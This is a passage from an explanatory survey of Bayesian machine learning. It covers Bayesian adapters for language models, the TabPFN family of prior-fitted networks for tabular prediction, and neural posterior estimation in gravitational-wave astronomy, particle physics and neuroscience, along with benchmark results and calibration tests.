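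They then gave the model 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, followed by the same statements in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. A useful uncertainty score should be higher for the Samoan versions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen English one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

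| Model and score | Detection of Samoan | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning, total uncertainty | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network, total uncertainty | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten sampled networks, total uncertainty | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten sampled networks, epistemic part only | 0.95 | 4.40 |

The last rise, from 0.90 to 0.95, came from measuring only the disagreement among the networks, as the theory of the two kinds of uncertainty predicts. Many English sentences could end in several ways, and this measure excludes the uncertainty that results. However, the sampled networks were slightly worse at completing the English statements.

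Duffield and colleagues also tried collecting all the samples from one long chain. The epistemic score then fell to 0.17, far below guessing, so it marked the English statements as the unfamiliar ones. They think the chain stayed in one region, where the samples were too similar to give different predictions. This makes it important that they didn't also test ten ordinary networks trained without noise. By their own analysis, the noise becomes very small when there is a lot of data, so an ordinary ensemble might have done about as well. The test was also easy because it used a hundred statements in a different language, while a guardrail would have to detect unfamiliar situations described in familiar words.

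A less prominent experiment in the same paper may suit Bayesian methods better. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one book after another, using the Laplace posterior from each book as the prior for the next. The model quickly lost its ability to predict the earlier books under ordinary fine-tuning, but mostly kept it under the Bayesian method. This supports the view at the Dagstuhl seminar that updating a model on new data is one of the better uses for a posterior.

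### Small datasets, bigger models and pretraining

By mid-2026, Bayesian adapters had been tested on language models with up to 14 billion weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, the benchmark by Colin Samplawski and colleagues that found gains in active learning, used Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion weights up to that size. On a standard set of science questions, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and the added-noise method at every size. With ordinary fine-tuning, larger models were also better calibrated, which leaves less miscalibration for a Bayesian method to correct.

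In another test, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on increasingly large versions of Winogrande. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities when there were few examples, but all the methods performed about the same with the largest training sets. Bayes' rule predicts this, since more data narrow the posterior.

When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical scans, ordinary adapters still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the confidence of most Bayesian adapters fell. Temperature scaling again did well. The researchers conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably use temperature scaling, even though their team includes the developers of one of the Bayesian methods tested.

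Most of these methods also take a lot of computation to run, because each answer requires ten passes through the entire language model even though only the adapter changes. The Laplace method avoids this, but its memory use grew much faster with model size than the other methods' did.

None of these papers describes a deployed product that uses a Bayesian adapter, although a company could use one without saying so publicly. Sommer and Rügamer see the best prospects in tasks where a language model chooses among fixed options, such as medical triage, because it is clear what a probability refers to in those tasks.

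There is good evidence that Bayesian methods improve calibration after fine-tuning on small datasets, with modest training overhead. There is very little evidence that they help in pretraining, where a model acquires most of its knowledge. The main exception is IVON's improvement on GPT-2, which did not depend on averaging over a posterior. Yang and colleagues consider the case for Bayesian pretraining unclear, because the datasets are huge and large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated.

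### What an adapter can't be uncertain about

A more basic objection to this line of work is that every network sampled from an adapter's posterior shares the same frozen model, so if pretraining left that model with a false belief, the samples will tend to share it. Suppose the model learned explanation A, which gives an accident a probability of 0.9, but never learned explanation B, which gives it 0.2. Sampled adapters might then give probabilities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93. This close agreement would look like knowledge, but the samples would agree only because they can differ so little from one another.

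When viewed as a distribution over a complete layer, BLoB's posterior has zero variance in most directions, meaning that it treats the layer as certain in those directions. With $B$ fixed, changing the 32,768 weights in $A$ can move the layer in at most 32,768 independent directions out of 16.8 million, or one in 512.

Sommer and Rügamer argue for sampling only a small part of a large model and treating the pretrained weights as a fixed extractor of useful features. They call this a pragmatic path, and for many tasks it is reasonable. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 500 records is mostly uncertain about how the model's general knowledge applies to those records, and an adapter can express that uncertainty. Duffield and colleagues found that sampling under 3% of a model's weights can be enough to flag unfamiliar text.

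The reply works less well for a guardrail of the kind Bengio proposes, because the dangerous errors would be mistakes about how the world works, and a language model forms most of its beliefs about the world in pretraining. Pretraining with IVON would give every weight some uncertainty from the start. But IVON's bell curves are centered on a single solution, so they would still leave out an explanation like B, which lies in a distant region of the posterior.

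## TabPFN and prediction from tables of data

The Bayesian methods tried on language models mostly improved the models' probabilities but barely changed their accuracy. The clearest case of a Bayesian idea beating other methods on accuracy comes from prediction on tables of data. For example, a hospital might keep a table with one row per patient, columns for age, blood pressure and earlier visits, and a final column recording whether the patient was readmitted. The task is to predict that final column for new patients.

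For about 20 years the best tools for predicting from tables were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. Neural networks struggled, partly because tables have so little in common. The number 7 can mean entirely different things in two tables, whereas a word means much the same thing from one document to another.

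TabPFN, a neural network developed mainly at the University of Freiburg, overtook tree-based models on small tables in 2025. It is a prior-fitted network, a design that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (December 2021).

### Training on invented datasets

A prior-fitted network learns from datasets that a computer makes up. Each round of training has five steps:

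1. Draw a data-generating process from the prior, such as a small neural network with random weights.
2. Use that process to generate a dataset of inputs and labels.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Give the dataset to a transformer, which outputs probabilities for the hidden labels.
5. Adjust the transformer's weights to raise the log probability of the true labels, then start again with a new process.

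After millions of training rounds, the weights stay fixed. A user enters a real table with labeled and unlabeled rows, and the transformer predicts the missing labels in one pass, without training on that table.

In the original design, the transformer treats each row as one item. It processes each labeled row using the other labeled rows, and each unlabeled row using only the labeled ones. It gets no information about row order, which has no meaning in this kind of data. If the label is a number, the transformer divides the possible values into ranges and outputs a probability for each range.

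This is amortized inference. The amortized networks described earlier output a distribution over some unknown quantity behind the data, but a prior-fitted network skips that stage and outputs the posterior predictive directly, and its output doesn't show which explanations it is averaging over.

### Why the log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Write $\phi$ for the transformer's weights, $D$ for the labeled rows, and $x$ and $y$ for a row whose label is hidden. Training minimizes the average log loss over datasets drawn from the prior:

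$$\ell(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\phi(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(y\mid x,D)$ inside the average splits the loss in two:

$$\ell(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

The second term doesn't contain $\phi$, so training can't change it. The first term is the divergence between the true posterior predictive and the transformer's output, which is zero only when the two are the same. Lowering the loss therefore brings the output closer to the posterior predictive, without anyone computing a posterior.

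The earlier example shows why this works. Networks A and B had prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, fitted the data equally well, and gave an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose these are the only two processes that could generate the data. Among all the invented datasets that look like $D$, 60% come from A and 40% from B, and the transformer has no way to distinguish them. The event happens in 62% of them, so a forecast of 0.62 has the lowest average loss, about 0.66. A transformer that always answered 0.9 would have a loss of 0.94, and the extra 0.28 is the divergence term.

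Training a prior-fitted network requires only a program that can generate data. Sampling and variational methods need formulas for the prior and the likelihood, so a prior-fitted network can use some priors that those methods can't.

The derivation assumes, however, that the transformer can represent the right answer and that training finds it. It also applies only to average performance over the prior. A kind of dataset that turns up once in a million draws contributes roughly a millionth of the loss, so predicting badly on it barely raises the total.

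### Checks against exact answers

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, where a formula gives the exact posterior predictive. The transformer's averages and error bars were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones and got closer as the number of training datasets grew. No formula was available when the Gaussian process had unknown settings, but the transformer came closer to the right answer than a standard sampling method and was at least 1,000 times as fast.

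They also used it to imitate Bayesian neural networks, the main subject of the earlier sections. The transformer performed as well as a variational method while running about 1,000 times as fast, and as well as a sampling method while running about 10,000 times as fast. The Bayesian networks were tiny, with two layers of at most 64 units, and the speed comparisons exclude the time spent training the transformer.

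*Universal priors* (2026) describes a similar check on a different statistical problem. The researchers chose priors with only 2, 5 or 10 possibilities so that they could compute the exact Bayesian answer. A transformer pretrained on synthetic data differed from that answer by very little compared with how far the exact answer itself fell short of the ideal.

### TabPFN's prior over causal models

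Real tables need a richer prior than random neural networks. TabPFN uses structural causal models, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects and a formula for each arrow. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program generates a table from such a model. The program first picks the table's size and difficulty, then draws a random diagram without loops. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the top of the diagram and passes them along the arrows. Some arrows apply a small neural network, others apply a decision tree or sort the values into categories, and each adds some noise. The program then picks some points in the diagram at random to be the columns and one to be the label.

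Because the choice is random, a column may cause the label, result from it, or share a cause with it. Finally, the program distorts some values and, since real tables have gaps, deletes others. Hollmann and colleagues trained each version of TabPFN on about 100 million of these tables.

The methods in the earlier sections could not handle this prior. A sampler would have to search the space of all possible diagrams as well as the formulas on every arrow, whereas the transformer only has to be trained on examples drawn from the prior.

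### The 2025 results

The first TabPFN, published in 2023, handled up to 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. The version that Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025 handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and its data could include categories and missing values. That covers a lot of practical work, since about three quarters of the datasets on OpenML, a popular site for sharing datasets, have fewer than 10,000 rows.

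The evaluation covered 29 classification datasets and 28 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. TabPFN's rivals included the three leading gradient-boosted tree programs, XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, with up to four hours of tuning per dataset. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on classification and beat even an ensemble of the strongest rivals. The table compares it with CatBoost, using scores that set the best method on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0.

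| Task | TabPFN, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, default | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.752 | 0.822 |
| Regression | 0.923 | 0.968 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

Untuned TabPFN beat tuned CatBoost on both tasks, but these scores make the margins look larger than they are in practice. If the worst method on a dataset had an accuracy of 90% and the best 92%, a gap of 0.13 on this scale would be about a quarter of a percentage point. CatBoost also won on some individual datasets.

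The classification score measures how well a method ranks the cases, and rescaling the method's confidence wouldn't change that ranking. So temperature scaling, which matched many of the Bayesian methods for language models, can't explain this result. TabPFN's probabilities were also useful for more than ranking. After seeing where 1,000 photons had landed in a simulated double-slit experiment, it predicted the striped pattern of light in 1.2 seconds. CatBoost did substantially worse, even when tuned for the task.

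Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, which a university group can afford.

### From 10,000 rows to a million

Noah Hollmann and Frank Hutter, two of the researchers behind TabPFN, are now at Prior Labs, which develops it. Most of the row and column limits below are the company's own figures, from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Date | Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
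| December 2021 | First prior-fitted networks | 30 labeled rows in the table tests | Up to 100 | Not listed |
| 2023 | TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| January 2025 | TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| November 2025 | TabPFN-2.5 | 50,000 at launch, later 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| May 2026 | TabPFN-3 | 1 million | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| September 2026 | TabPFN-3.5 | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

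The first paper appeared in December 2021. Leading results on tables of a practical size came about three years later, in January 2025, and leading results on a benchmark with tables of up to 100,000 rows took almost four years, until November 2025. Even the latest version is small, with about 1/800 as many weights as GPT-3.

That benchmark is *TabArena*, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built by choosing 51 datasets by hand from 1,053. It is the field's best-known leaderboard, but it isn't fully independent of TabPFN, because Hutter and Lennart Purucker worked on both. When TabArena launched in June 2025, pretrained models such as TabPFN v2 dominated on small datasets, while gradient-boosted trees were still strong contenders overall.

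Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the new version beat tuned tree-based models on TabArena and matched AutoGluon, a system that takes four hours to combine many models, including the previous TabPFN. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the next version beat tuned ensembles of each of the three leading tree programs in at least 80% of comparisons.

Google, NVIDIA and Amazon have since built rivals to TabPFN. Google trained TabFM on large amounts of synthetic data (Google Research, *Introducing TabFM*), and NVIDIA (2026) announced its own model in September. TabPFN-3.5 led TabFM by 84 points on TabArena's rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 62% of head-to-head comparisons. In November, Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that a new Amazon model led all single models on TabArena.

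The University of Freiburg reports that TabPFN has been downloaded over 3 million times and that the software company SAP plans to buy Prior Labs. By contrast, no one has described a deployed product that uses the Bayesian adapters.

Tests by researchers in medicine and finance have had more mixed results. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Pretrained table models were the strongest family, but tree models and tuned conventional networks stayed competitive and often did better when time was limited. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings better than tree models and a fine-tuned language model, though on only one task. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) states its finding in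 its title.

The evidence supports a moderate lead for TabPFN on small and medium-sized tables, and the developers' own figures are among the most favorable estimates.

### When real data don't resemble the prior

TabArena includes only datasets in which the test rows are a random sample of all the rows. TabPFN's early priors described mostly this kind of data, so the benchmark tested the model where its assumptions held.

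Many real tasks are different. For example, the labeled rows might come from patients at 20 hospitals, while the user wants predictions for a 21st. Patients at one hospital resemble one another in ways that don't carry over to the next. If none of the invented datasets had this structure, the prior would be misspecified. The transformer would closely approximate the posterior predictive for the wrong problem, and better inference couldn't correct that.

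*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases in BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. Pretrained table models were clearly the best on half of the datasets and tied with the best conventional model on another fifth. But they lost to tuned trees and conventional neural networks on tables that required predictions about new groups, such as new hospitals, and on tables with over 100,000 rows. Once the researchers accounted for these two properties, other difficulties, such as predicting later data from earlier data, made no significant difference.

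Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs or helped build the models that lost, which makes these findings more credible. The result on large datasets conflicts with Prior Labs' report a month earlier that TabPFN-3 beat trees tuned for eight hours on 13 large datasets of the company's choosing. On BeyondArena's 22 large datasets, TabPFN-3 fell far behind. The results may differ partly because BeyondArena also included tuned conventional networks, which were often the strongest rivals.

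Prior Labs responded by changing the prior for TabPFN-3.5, adding invented datasets in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The new version matched the best rivals on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, although conventional networks kept their lead when larger tables were included. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Prior Labs let TabPFN see which group each row belonged to, unlike BeyondArena's standard procedure, and had also doubled the width of the network. Still, the result shows that developers using this method can correct a bad assumption by writing a better data generator and training again. They first need to find out that the assumption is bad, which Prior Labs learned from a benchmark with known answers.

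### Which part won?

TabPFN combines a Bayesian target, synthetic data and a transformer. The first two are hard to separate because the distribution that generates the synthetic data is the prior. Anyone who trains a network with log loss on a stream of synthetic datasets is approximating a posterior predictive distribution, whether or not they think of it that way.

The 2021 experiments give some evidence about the rest. Müller and colleagues compared eight methods on about 20 small tables, each with 30 labeled rows.

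| Method | Average rank (lower is better) | Calibration error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-fitted network, neural network prior | 2.79 | 2.5% | 13 seconds |
| XGBoost | 3.36 | 6.6% | 21 hours |
| Prior-fitted network, Gaussian process prior | 3.83 | 6.7% | About the same as the first |
| Bayesian neural network, variational | 5.00 | 8.9% | 12 hours |

The two prior-fitted networks differed mainly in their priors, and only one beat XGBoost, so the transformer and the Bayesian training objective weren't enough without a good prior. The variational network was also Bayesian but did worse than both. It had to approximate a posterior over weights for every table, and its prior was narrower than the winning prior, which also covered many network designs.

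Later developments also suggest that progress came from the data. TabPFN v2 handled ten times as many rows as v1 with fewer weights, so its progress didn't come from a larger model. Kong attributes Mitra-v2's lead to a wider mix of synthetic data. But architecture mattered too. Prior Labs reached a million rows partly by compressing each row before comparing it with the others, a design it adopted from a rival model, TabICL.

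Some evidence also suggests that the Bayesian target improved TabPFN's calibration. When Purucker and colleagues recalibrated the models' probabilities after training, most models improved, but TabPFN-2.6 got worse, as one would expect if its probabilities were already about right. RealMLP, a conventional network, got worse too, so good calibration doesn't require a Bayesian method.

Other facts fit the Bayesian account less well. The exact posterior predictive doesn't depend on the order of the columns, yet TabPFN-3.5 averages eight predictions made from reshuffled copies of the table. Fine-tuning on real tables improved TabPFN-2.5, which suggests its synthetic prior was missing something. TabPFN-3, trained only on synthetic data, later outperformed that fine-tuned version.

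I think TabPFN's success came mostly from its synthetic prior, and the transformer made that prior usable. Bayesian theory explains why training on synthetic data should work and why the resulting model needs so little tuning. The approach succeeded after researchers stopped trying to compute a posterior over a network's weights and instead used ordinary training to teach a network to approximate the posterior predictive. Existing chips and software already handled that kind of training well.

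### The case for prior-fitted networks, and the objections

Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, expect these networks to "dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction." They argue that computing power is growing much faster than the supply of real data in many fields, and that synthetic data let researchers use the extra computing power to improve predictions. David Rügamer, one of the group, also co-wrote the 2026 paper in favor of sampling a network's weights, so the two approaches don't come from opposing groups.

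One objection to prior-fitted networks is that they aren't guaranteed to approach the exact answer on a particular dataset, whereas sampling methods approach it if they run for long enough. Another is that their forecasts don't show the explanations behind them. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, partly answer the second objection. They trained a transformer to output samples from the posterior over a model's hidden quantities, and these were about as good as samples from standard methods. The models were common statistical ones, far simpler than TabPFN's causal diagrams.

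More worryingly, a prior-fitted network can fail on data that its prior does cover. Müller, Reuter and colleagues trained one on coin flips, drawing a new bias for the coin each time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is 90% after eight heads in a row and 99% after 98. The network couldn't distinguish these cases, because a transformer combines its inputs by taking weighted averages, and the average of eight identical flips is the same as the average of 98. More training wouldn't have helped, because this design can't represent the right answer. TabPFN v2 avoids the problem by adding random noise to the inputs so that no two rows are identical.

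Müller, Reuter and colleagues also tried a general test of whether a network's forecasts are Bayesian. In the example with A and B, suppose we imagine one more event of the same kind. If it happens, the forecast rises from 0.62 to 0.81, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to 0.31. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 0.62, because imagined data contain no new information. In a small experiment, they fed a prior-fitted network data generated from its own forecasts, and its uncertainty shrank slightly over the first few steps and then held steady. So the network was close to Bayesian but became certain a little too easily. Such errors are one source of the amortization gap.

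Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when a real dataset lies too far from the prior. On such a dataset, exact Bayesian inference would converge on the closest explanation the prior allows, which would still be wrong. A prior-fitted network sometimes does better than exact inference and sometimes worse, and Müller, Reuter and colleagues call understanding these failures an open challenge.

They also expect that non-Bayesian methods will probably always suit language modeling and other very large problems better, though they give no argument for this. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the prior has less influence when a dataset is large, but they doubt that this will hold prior-fitted networks back soon, partly because ensembles still improve large image models. The concession about language modeling comes from the method's strongest advocates, and it limits what we can infer from TabPFN's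 three-year rise about Bayesian methods at the frontier. If the reason is that abundant data leave few plausible explanations to average over, the concession applies less to questions on which even a huge body of text is consistent with several explanations. A guardrail like Scientist AI would most need to get those questions right.

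## Simulation-based inference in physics and biology

TabPFN predicts labels without showing which explanations it averages over. Scientists often want the explanation itself, such as the masses of two black holes that merged, and a measure of how certain it is. Simulation-based inference provides both by training a network on simulated experiments. Physicists already use it on real data, and in gravitational-wave astronomy they can check its answers against slower methods they trust.

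### How neural posterior estimation works

The most direct version is neural posterior estimation, which Papamakarios and Murray introduced in 2016. It applies amortized inference, as in the earlier infection-rate example, to a scientific simulator. The network trains on simulated datasets with realistic measurement noise and learns to output a probability density over the parameters $\theta$ that generated each dataset. Scientists then give it a real observation and sample from the density it outputs.

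A posterior can be curved, lopsided or split into separate regions, so a simple bell curve is often too crude to describe it. Many of these networks use a normalizing flow instead. The flow draws random numbers $u$ from a bell curve and passes them through a chain of reversible functions, $f_D$, whose settings depend on the data. Because the functions are reversible, the density of the result has an exact formula:

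$$q(\theta\mid D)=\pi\big(f_D^{-1}(\theta)\big)\,\big|\det J_{f_D^{-1}}(\theta)\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is the density of the bell curve, and the last factor corrects for stretching. Suppose that for one recording the flow computes a mass as $\theta=30+2u$. The masses then center on 30 and spread twice as widely as $u$, so the density halves. Real flows use much more flexible functions, which can bend the bell curve into complicated shapes. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, can replace the flow. It turns random noise into posterior samples in many small steps.

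### Twenty seconds per black-hole merger

When two black holes spiral together, they send out gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that the LIGO and Virgo detectors record. Fifteen parameters describe a merger, including the two masses, the distance, the direction in the sky and the spin of each black hole. Physicists can simulate the signal for any parameter values. A conventional sampler typically runs the simulator millions of times for each event, which takes hours to months depending on the length of the signal and the detail of the simulator.

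In *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021), Dax, Green and colleagues moved most of that work into training. Their system, DINGO, learned from 5 million simulated signals in about 10 days on one GPU. The detectors' background noise changes from event to event, so DINGO also takes as input a measurement of the noise from around the time of each event. An earlier network by some of the same researchers had to be retrained for every new event.

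DINGO then analyzed eight real mergers in about 20 seconds each. The team compared its posteriors with those of the standard code using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones. The divergence averaged 0.0009, close to the 0.0007 between two runs of the standard code with different random seeds. Switching to another simulator of the same signals produces a divergence of about 0.02, so for these events the network's error was much smaller than the physicists' uncertainty about the simulator.

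### How importance sampling corrects the network

Good results on eight events don't guarantee a good result on the ninth, and running the slow sampler every time as a check would defeat the purpose. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, added a faster check. It treats the network's samples as proposals and gives each one a weight:

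$$w_i=\frac{p(D\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid D)}$$

The weight for each parameter value is its prior density times its likelihood, divided by the density the network assigned to it. Values that the network proposes too rarely therefore get larger weights than those it proposes too often.

In the example of networks A and B, the true posterior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but suppose an inference network proposes them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Of 1,000 samples, about 900 are A and 100 are B. Up to a shared constant, each A has a weight of $0.6/0.9=0.67$ and each B a weight of $0.4/0.1=4$. The weighted totals are 600 for A and 400 for B, matching the true posterior. Weighting lowers the forecast for the event from 0.83 to the correct 0.62.

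The spread of the weights shows how bad the proposal was. Researchers summarize it as the sample efficiency:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A perfect proposal gives equal weights and an efficiency of 100%. In the example the efficiency is 50%, so the 1,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 500 samples from the true posterior. A very low efficiency is a sign that the result is unreliable.

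The team tested this on 42 real mergers with two simulators. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one and 4.4% with the other, enough to get thousands of effective samples from 100,000 proposals. The correction mattered for some events, including one 2015 signal for which it cut the divergence from the standard code on the worst parameter from 0.053 to 0.002. Low efficiency also exposed failures. It was about 0.001% on a recording that contained only a burst of detector noise, and about 0.01% on data that the team had deliberately altered to mislead the network.

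The average weight also estimates $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule. In a problem with 15 parameters, DINGO estimated $\log p(D)$ about ten times as precisely as a standard sampler did.

But the check covers only the samples the network proposes. If the network never proposed B, all the samples would be A, their weights would be equal, and the efficiency would be 100% with a forecast of 0.9. Training discourages this because the log score heavily penalizes a network that gives almost no density to the true parameters, but it does so less strongly for situations that are rare in training.

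The check also requires a formula for the likelihood. Gravitational-wave physicists have one, but many scientists use simulation-based inference because they lack one. A guardrail that used this check would need a way to calculate the prior and likelihood of each explanation it proposed.

### Neutron stars in one second

Speed matters most for neutron-star mergers, because they can also give off light that fades quickly. In 2017, astronomers found the light from one such merger 11 hours after the gravitational waves arrived. DINGO didn't work for these events at first, because it became unreliable on signals longer than about 16 seconds and a neutron-star signal lasts for minutes.

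*Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a version that infers all 17 parameters in one second, including importance sampling. The fastest comparable methods needed 6 minutes to locate the source and 2 hours for a full analysis. An approximate program called BAYESTAR also locates sources within seconds, but the new network's search areas were typically about 30% smaller. On the 2017 event, the network reproduced the published results with an importance-sampling efficiency of 10.8%. Its average efficiencies across four sets of tests ranged from 31% to 63%.

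The researchers write that the full problem is too hard for existing network designs, so they use physics to simplify it. They make a quick first estimate of one combination of the two masses and use it to predict roughly how the signal's frequency rises. They remove that pattern and compress what remains by a factor of about 100. They also train the network to work with a narrow prior around the first estimate. Amortized inference worked here partly because physicists already knew a great deal about the signal.

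### How much physicists rely on it in 2026

The method has since spread to harder analyses. Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, added six parameters that are zero if Einstein's theory is right. The first gravitational-wave signal ever detected showed a mild departure from zero. To see whether noise could explain it, they analyzed 1,000 simulated signals that obeyed Einstein's theory, and 11.5% showed a departure at least as large. Running 1,000 analyses in a row would take about 20 years at the conventional sampler's speed on the real event, but less than a month at the network's speed.

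| Analysis | Parameters | Conventional time per event | Time with a trained network | Importance sampling included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black holes, 2021 | 15 | Hours to months | 20 seconds | No |
| Black holes, slower simulator, 2022 | 15 | Several months | 10 hours | Yes |
| Neutron stars, 2025 | 17 | 2 hours | 1 second | Yes |
| Tests of Einstein's theory, 2026 | 21 | 177 and 238 hours | 38 minutes and 4.4 hours | Yes |

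These times exclude training and were measured on different computers. In the slower cases, most of the remaining time goes to the correction, which has to run the simulator again.

Early networks were also inflexible, because each worked only for a fixed set of detectors and frequencies. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer that handled 48 real events with 17 combinations of detectors and frequency ranges. Its median efficiency was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for an older design. On simulated events, the median fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three. More detectors give a narrower posterior, which is harder for the network to match.

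Most of this work comes from one group of collaborators, so results from outside it are valuable. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) built a separate system at Monash University and tested it on 38 mergers. For 29 of them, efficiency was above 1% and the analysis took between 3 minutes and 1.5 hours. The other nine could take up to 35 hours, about as long as a conventional analysis. Pinchbeck and colleagues still call conventional samplers the gold standard.

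The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations were similarly cautious in their official catalog. According to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the catalog's methods, they analyzed new events with conventional methods and used DINGO to cross-check the results. Smaller projects rely on DINGO more. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) used it for most of its events because conventional sampling would have taken days to weeks for each.

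Neural posterior estimation produced accurate results on real gravitational waves about five years after it was introduced. Five years later, physicists were using it as a secondary method in the field's main catalog. That is quick compared with Bayesian deep learning, but physicists have been slow to make it their main method, even with strong evidence that it is accurate.

### The Higgs boson and a crab's stomach

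Particle physicists use a related method that learns to compare hypotheses. The ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looks for rare collisions that produce a Higgs boson with far more than its usual mass. Its physicists used to reduce each collision to one number and count the collisions in each range of values, which loses information.

Particle physicists now train networks to distinguish collisions simulated under one hypothesis from those simulated under another. If the training set has equal numbers of each and a network gives a collision a probability $s$ of coming from the first, then that collision is $s/(1-s)$ times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. An output of 0.8, for example, means the collision is four times as likely under the first. Multiplying these ratios over all the collisions shows which hypothesis fits better.

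In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) reanalyzed old data using simulation-based inference. The expected strength of the evidence for off-shell production rose from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. The old method would have needed roughly seven times as many collisions to match this, because such evidence usually grows with the square root of the amount of data. The actual result was 2.5 standard deviations, which means the real data happened to be more favorable than average. The analysis uses no prior and computes no posterior, so its success is stronger evidence for learning from simulations than for Bayesian methods.

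Biologists have used neural posterior estimation on models of nerve cells. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. The circuit model has 31 parameters, which set the strength of the cells' electrical currents and of the connections between cells. The posterior included very different settings that produced almost the same rhythm. A point estimate would have given only one of these settings, and a biologist might have concluded that the circuit has to work that way. The study is not evidence that biologists use the method routinely.

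### Overconfident posteriors and how to test for them

Outside gravitational-wave astronomy, scientists often have no trusted answer to compare their results with. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested neural posterior estimation, several other neural methods and an older family of non-neural methods. All of them could produce overconfident (too narrow) posteriors.

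The test measures coverage. A researcher draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and checks whether the network's 90% region contains those parameters. Over many repetitions, the region should contain them 90% of the time. If it contains them only 70% of the time, scientists who trust the region will reject the true parameters in 30% of cases rather than the 10% they expect.

Simulation-based calibration is a more detailed version. For each simulated dataset, the researcher draws, say, 99 samples of a parameter from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the true value. If the posterior is right, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean the posterior is too narrow, and too many in the middle mean it is too wide. DINGO's developers ran a similar test in 2021 on 1,000 simulated mergers and found no more deviation than chance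 would explain.

A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass these tests perfectly, like a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average every day. The tests also average over many datasets, so overconfidence on some can cancel out excessive caution on others.

Overconfidence is worse than underconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which returns to these findings, argues that science advances by ruling out false hypotheses. A posterior that is too wide fails to rule out some false hypotheses, but one that is too narrow can rule out the truth. Similarly, a guardrail with too narrow a posterior could dismiss a correct warning.

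Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors from several networks produced a more reliable one. This makes sense because an inference network is a point estimate, so its output omits uncertainty about its weights. Amortized inference avoids the need for a posterior over weights, but ignoring uncertainty about the weights can still cause overconfidence, for which ensembling is a familiar remedy.

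### When the simulator is wrong

Coverage tests can't reveal a fault in the simulator, because they use the same simulator to produce the test data. If the simulator is even slightly wrong, the network may give a precise and plausible answer that is wrong.

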